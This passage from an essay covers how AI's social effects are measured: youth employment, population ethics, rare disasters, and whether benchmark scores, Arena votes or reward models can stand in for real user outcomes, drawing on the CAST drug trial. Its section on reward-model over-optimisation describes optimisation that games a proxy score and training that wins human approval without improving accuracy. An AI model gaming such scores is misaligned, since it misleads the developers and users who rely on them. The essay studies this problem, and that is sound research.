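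The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap had been 15% in July 2025. It came mainly from less hiring of young people, and appeared mostly where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

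Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these figures as a description, not as an estimate of AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they adjust for education, some differences began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. But the gap kept growing after rates peaked, and it remained when Brynjolfsson's team adjusted for occupations' sensitivity to rates. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain. AI is therefore a plausible cause of part of the gap, but the size of that part is not yet known.

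The gap also doesn't measure how many jobs were lost. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and five who would have taken exposed jobs take unexposed ones instead. Exposed occupations then employ 95 and unexposed ones 105, a gap of 9.5%, although everyone still has a job. In the ADP data, employment of all 22-to-25-year-olds was about 2% below its November 2022 level, while employment in every older age group had grown.

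Comparing companies that adopt AI with those that don't would have similar problems, because companies choose whether to adopt it and may take business from each other. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) expect evidence from many studies to be more informative than any one result.

Even a reliable count of lost jobs would cover only one kind of harm. It would not show what happened to the people who were not hired, or what customers gained from cheaper services.

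### Later generations and rare disasters

Researchers cannot use any of these methods to survey people who have not been born. They could estimate the effects on future people, but they would also need a rule for comparing populations of different sizes. Suppose one future has 10 billion people, each with a well-being of 8, and another has 100 billion, each with a well-being of 1. The totals are 80 billion and 100 billion, so the second future ranks higher by total well-being, even though its people have barely good lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion.

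One response is to subtract a critical level from each person's well-being before adding. With a critical level of 2, the futures score 60 billion and −100 billion. This avoids the conclusion, but someone has to choose the level, and a life with a well-being of 1 lowers the total even though it is worth living.

Disasters that haven't happened are missing from the data for a different reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $200 trillion. The expected loss is $200 billion a year, more than the estimated consumer surplus for March 2026. Yet there would be a 99% chance of no disaster in ten years, and until one happened, the surveys and employment figures would look the same as if there were no risk.

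A few years without a disaster are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance is the same every year, four years without one rule out only annual chances above about 53%, at 95% confidence. Estimates of rare disasters therefore have to rely on other evidence, such as smaller incidents, tests of what systems can do and reasoning about how they might fail. These estimates are much less certain than a survey average, and including one could change the total from positive to negative.

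### Is a total needed?

Some people think a total is meaningless because nobody can compare one person's well-being with another's. This is a strong objection to precise sums of happiness, because people can feel only their own. It is weaker if well-being means health, resources or what people can do, since others can observe these. Most people would also say that someone with a brain haemorrhage is worse off than someone with a mild headache. Rough comparisons like this can support some conclusions about society, but not a figure as precise as $172.3 billion.

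Others argue that partial indicators are enough for most decisions. The even policy in the three-person example makes everyone better off than before, so we can recommend it without choosing between the sum, the product and the minimum. Similarly, society may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how to rank B and C. Korinek and Balwit base their practical definition of social alignment on this idea. They call a system socially aligned if its choices never contradict generally agreed rankings, for example that saving lives is good. Researchers can look for violations of these rankings without calculating a total.

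Partial indicators don't help when they conflict on a matter that people disagree about. Between July 2025 and the middle of 2026, estimated consumer surplus rose by more than half while the employment gap for young workers widened. Anyone who judges the overall change good or bad is weighting the two, even if they never write the weights down. An explicit total at least lets others see and dispute the weights, if it comes with separate figures for the groups that gain and lose.

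A third position is that fair procedures should replace a total of everyone's benefits, as in Gabriel's argument for choosing principles fairly. Korinek and Balwit warn that even a perfect altruist who gave an AI system their own idea of society's goals would become a dictator if that idea was wrong or if society changed its mind. Democratic procedures allow people to correct such mistakes. Rights can also protect someone whose loss would be outweighed in a total by other people's gains.

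Procedures have problems too. When preferences form a cycle, as with hospitals, schools and tax cuts, the order of the votes can decide the winner. Sen showed that even minimal personal rights can conflict with what everyone prefers. In his example, a prudish man would most like nobody to read a scandalous book, but would rather read it himself than let a lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides about his own reading, the lewd man reads the book and the prude does not, although both would prefer that the prude read it instead.

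Future generations can't vote, and larger groups tend to agree on less, so a procedure for all of humanity might settle only a few questions. Participants still need evidence. A parliament deciding whether to tax AI companies and pay for young people's training would want to know how many young people AI has kept out of work, which the "Canaries" data don't yet show.

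## When a score at one level can stand in for another

Developers and governments often rely on a surrogate, such as a benchmark score or a win rate, because effects on jobs, health or learning take too long to measure. Medical researchers similarly use blood pressure in place of strokes, and call it a surrogate endpoint. They have learned from trials that a surrogate can improve while more patients die.

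### The CAST trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that doctors wanted to suppress them because these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping blood. Drugs that stopped the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested this idea. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, researchers gave 755 patients one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and gave 743 a placebo. They stopped the trial after an average of ten months because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5).

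The drugs had suppressed the extra beats. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that dangerous rhythms and episodes of poor blood supply were about equally common in both groups, but were more often fatal in patients on the drugs. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* links the extra deaths to scar tissue and poor blood supply left by the patients' heart attacks.

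An invented example shows how a drug can improve a surrogate measure and worsen the outcome. Suppose extra heartbeats raise a patient's risk of death by 2 percentage points if they continue, and the drug raises it by 4 points through some other effect on the heart. The extra beats stop in 80% of patients who take the drug and in 10% of those who don't.

| Risk of death | Without the drug | With the drug |
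|---|---|---|
| Extra beats stop | 2% | 6% |
| Extra beats continue | 4% | 8% |
| All patients | 3.8% | 6.4% |

In both columns, patients whose extra beats stop are less likely to die. A doctor who knew only this correlation, and that the drug stops extra beats, would prescribe the drug even though it raises the death rate by more than two-thirds.

### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a surrogate can replace the true outcome in a trial. By his definition, which *Informed decision-making* quotes, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* gives four conditions, which we can write as follows:

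- P(T | Z) ≠ P(T): the treatment affects the outcome.
- P(S | Z) ≠ P(S): the treatment affects the surrogate.
- P(T | S) ≠ P(T): the outcome depends on the surrogate.
- P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S): once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome.

The last condition is the hardest to meet because it rules out any effect of the treatment on the outcome that bypasses the surrogate. The drug in the example fails this condition because a patient whose extra beats stop has a 6% risk of death with the drug and a 2% risk without it.

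Few surrogates could meet Prentice's criteria. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard very high and probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice. They are mainly useful here for showing what to look for. A surrogate that meets them for one treatment can also fail them for another.

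The mathematics trial in Turkey is an example of such a failure. Practice marks are presumably a reasonable guide to exam marks for students who practise with a textbook. But students with the unrestricted chatbot did better in practice and worse in the exam than they did, so their practice marks can't be interpreted in the same way.

A medical surrogate such as a count of extra heartbeats is measured for each patient, but a model has one IFEval score for all its users. Prentice's last condition therefore implies that any two models with the same score are equally good for their users. This is hard to believe of IFEval, which doesn't check whether an answer is true, or of Arena ratings, since models with nearly identical ratings can have very different strengths.

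### Correlations do not chain

IFEval scores can fail to predict how well users do even when the scores predict votes and votes predict how well users do. This can happen even if one of those two correlations is high.

Let A be instruction scores, B votes and C user outcomes, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose A and B correlate at 0.9, close to the figure for IFEval and Arena across 23 models, and B and C correlate at 0.4, which is an invented figure. We can split A and C into a part that B predicts and a remainder:

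A = 0.9B + a remainder with variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19

C = 0.4B + a remainder with variance 1 − 0.4² = 0.84

The parts that B predicts contribute 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to the correlation between A and C. The remainders can be related in any way, because neither of the known correlations contains information about them. If they move together perfectly, they add √(0.19 × 0.84), or about 0.40, and if they move in exactly opposite directions, they subtract the same amount. In general,

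r_AC lies between r_AB × r_BC − √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²)) and r_AB × r_BC + √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²))

Here the correlation between instruction scores and outcomes can be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.76. The same bounds hold for rank correlations. The table gives ranks for five invented models and two possible sets of outcomes.

| Model | Instructions | Votes | Outcomes, case 1 | Outcomes, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
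| P | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

In both cases, instruction scores correlate with votes at 0.9, and votes correlate with outcomes at 0.4. But the correlation between instruction scores and outcomes is 0 in case 1 and 0.7 in case 2. Most of the difference comes from model Q, which follows instructions best but has the worst user outcomes in case 1 and the best in case 2.

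We can be sure that A and C are positively related only if the squares of the two known correlations add up to more than 1. If one correlation is 0.9, the other has to be above 0.44. Two correlations of 0.7 are not quite enough, since they allow anything from −0.02 to 1. In practice the range is wider, because researchers estimate each correlation from a limited number of models, and often from different ones.

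### What a correlation across models leaves unanswered

A correlation of 0.9 between a benchmark and user outcomes would be good evidence that people do better on average with higher-scoring models, but it wouldn't show how much better. The correlation could be the same whether the best model saved its users an hour a day or a second a day. In the programming study by Mozannar and colleagues, large differences in benchmark scores came with much smaller differences in programmers' speed.

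An average benefit doesn't show that a particular user would gain by switching models. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned 300 professional translators to work with one of 13 models or without AI. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators finished 12.3% faster. But those who had been slower than the median on a first task without AI gained 21.1%, while the faster half gained 4.9%, too little to distinguish from no gain.

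A correlation between a score and user outcomes does not show that training a model to raise the score would help users. Such training rewards anything that raises the score, including habits that don't help users. We need experiments to predict its effect, in which researchers raise a score and measure how user outcomes change.

### Over-optimising a proxy

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports such an experiment, run at OpenAI. The researchers optimized a score from a reward model, which predicts people's choices between answers. Checking the results against new human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models learned to predict its choices.

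The researchers then optimised answers for a proxy in two ways. They either trained a model by reinforcement learning or had it write n answers and kept the one that the proxy scored highest. The gold score rose at first and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. For the best of n answers, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a statistical measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write. The constant α measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and β measures how strongly further optimisation lowers it.

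With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, taking the best of 6 answers raises the gold score by about 0.75. The gain peaks at 1 with about 150 answers and falls back to 0.75 with about 22,000. A developer who watched only the proxy score would see it rise throughout. Larger proxies and those trained on more comparisons allowed higher gold scores.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall alone. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with equal variance, only half of any gain in the proxy score is real, but quality still improves. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

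Some newer training methods use people's choices directly, without a separate reward model, but they still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replaced the gold score. Correcting for answer length during training did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

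Collecting more preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The greatest gain a developer can get grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If K is much smaller than log M, the developer misses possible improvements, and if it is much larger, the extra optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Taken literally, the formula implies that a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double the gain. The square root of the logarithm fitted the results well, but for the smallest proxy the logarithm alone fitted about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain.

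All three studies used a model in place of people, so none of them tested human preferences directly. Even a gold model that captured preferences perfectly would not show whether what people choose benefits them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labelers may pick answers that only appear to do what they want. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, training raised people's approval of answers while accuracy hardly changed.

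### Construct validity

A score can predict something without measuring it. AlignEval, a benchmark from Liu and colleagues, tests how well a model judges other models' answers, not how good its own answers are. When combined with IFEval, its ranking of 23 models correlates at 0.94 with Arena's. The prediction works because models that write good answers also tend to be good judges. But a developer who trained a model only to judge better could raise its AlignEval score without making its answers more appealing.

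Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about what a test is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Andrew Bean also led the Oxford medical trial.

Of these benchmarks, 78% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. This was often true of alignment benchmarks, because people disagree about what a word like "harmlessness" covers. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence for the benchmark's validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately.

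One way to test validity is to check whether tests of the same concept agree with each other more than with tests of other concepts. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran this check on 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Rankings from safety benchmarks with the same stated concept, such as bias, often correlated weakly. Accuracy on BBQ, a common measure of bias, agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. BBQ's questions describe ambiguous situations in which the right answer is that nobody can tell, so a model can fail through prejudice or poor reasoning.

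The use of a judge model in both benchmarks predicted their agreement better than a shared claim to measure the same thing. Agreement between AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard is therefore weak evidence that either measures what people want, because their judges may favor the same kinds of answers. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't prove a safety benchmark is bad, since a concept like bias may have several unrelated parts.

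### The measures side by side

The table compares the main measures in the order in which the previous sections introduced them.

| Measure | What it observes | Compared with | Over what period | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program check (IFEval) | Whether a reply meets set constraints | A fixed rule | One reply | Whether the reply is true, relevant or useful |
| Users' votes (Arena) | Which answer a visitor prefers | Another model's answer | One conversation, usually short | Whether either answer is right, and what it leads to |
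| Judge model (AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard) | Which answer another model prefers | A baseline model's answer | One reply | Whether people would agree |
| Company A/B test (GPT-4o) | Thumbs, choices and return visits | Users of the existing version | Not published | Whether users benefit or are only pleased |
| Programming trials | Time per task and tasks finished | Working without AI | Minutes to hours per task | Whether anyone needs the code or can maintain it |
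| Medical decision trial (Oxford) | Which condition and service people name | Usual sources, mostly web search | One sitting | What real patients do, and whether they recover |
| Patient trial (Penda Health) | Whether treatment fails | Clinicians without the tool | 14 days | Rare harms and later health |
| Learning trials | Marks without the tool | Practice without AI | Same day to a few weeks | What students remember later |
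| Well-being trials | How people say they feel | A waiting list or other conversations | Up to six weeks | Slow changes, such as growing dependence |
| Consumer surplus | Payment people want for giving up AI | A month without AI | One month per survey | Who gains, and harm to others |
| Employment records | Jobs by age and occupation | Less exposed occupations | Several years | Whether AI caused the change |

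What a chatbot is compared with matters as much as the outcome measured. Arena compares chatbots with each other, while the Oxford trial compared them with web search. A model could therefore win every vote on Arena and still be no more useful than a search engine. Even a perfect correlation between votes and outcomes wouldn't rule this out, because it would show only how the chatbots rank against each other.

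### A study that could validate a surrogate

Researchers could test whether a score can stand in for an outcome by randomly assigning people to many different models and collecting all the measures in the same study. For programming, they would give everyone similar tasks and include a control group without AI. They would run IFEval and a judge-based benchmark on each model, ask participants to choose between pairs of answers, and record time, quality and whether the code still worked a month later. They could then check which scores predict the outcomes, and whether user outcomes differ between models with equal scores.

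Such a study needs many models, because each adds only one data point to the correlation, and many people per model, because outcomes vary far more among people than among models. Suppose the outcome has a standard deviation of 1 among people, while the models' true average effects have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 400 people per model, chance variation would reduce a true correlation of 0.4 to about 0.36. Researchers would then need about 59 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. Including a control group of 400, the study would have 24,000 participants.

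In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, which shares its main title with the earlier translation experiment, Merali (2025) paid professionals $15 for a task that took about 26 minutes, or $30 if graders rated the result highly. At an average of $20 each, paying 24,000 people would cost $480,000, not counting expert graders and follow-up. If the models' effects varied half as much, the study would need four times as many people and cost nearly $2 million.

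These sums are large for a university team but small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Time may be a bigger obstacle, because models go out of date quickly. Researchers could save money by having each programmer try several models in random order. This wouldn't work in studies of learning, since a student can't unlearn a topic before trying the next model. The results would also apply to only one kind of outcome, so a score validated for programming would need another study to validate it for medical advice.

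The experiment with professionals is probably the nearest attempt so far. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers worked either with one of 13 models or without AI. For the tasks that needed only analysis and writing, graders also marked answers the models wrote alone. These marks rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models averaged above 6. But people who used a model averaged about 4.35 whichever one they had, compared with 3.52 for people without AI.

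A model's own grade was a poor surrogate for the quality of its users' work, because people improved on the weakest models' answers and made the strongest models' answers worse. The grade may have been a better surrogate for speed, since people took about 8% less time for each year of progress in the models. In the translation experiment, by contrast, translators' grades rose with the size of the model, so how well the surrogate works may depend on the profession.

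Merali's study of 13 models compared outcomes with training compute and release dates, not with votes or instruction scores. With so few models, a study can reliably detect only correlations across models of about 0.7 or more. RealHumanEval measured benchmark scores, preferences and productivity together, but for only seven models. RSI Arena had benchmark scores and votes for ten models but no user outcomes.

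A developer that only wants to know whether training on votes helps its own users could run a much smaller trial. It could train a copy of its current model on votes and randomly assign people to the copy or the original. With about 3,100 people, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation in the outcome.
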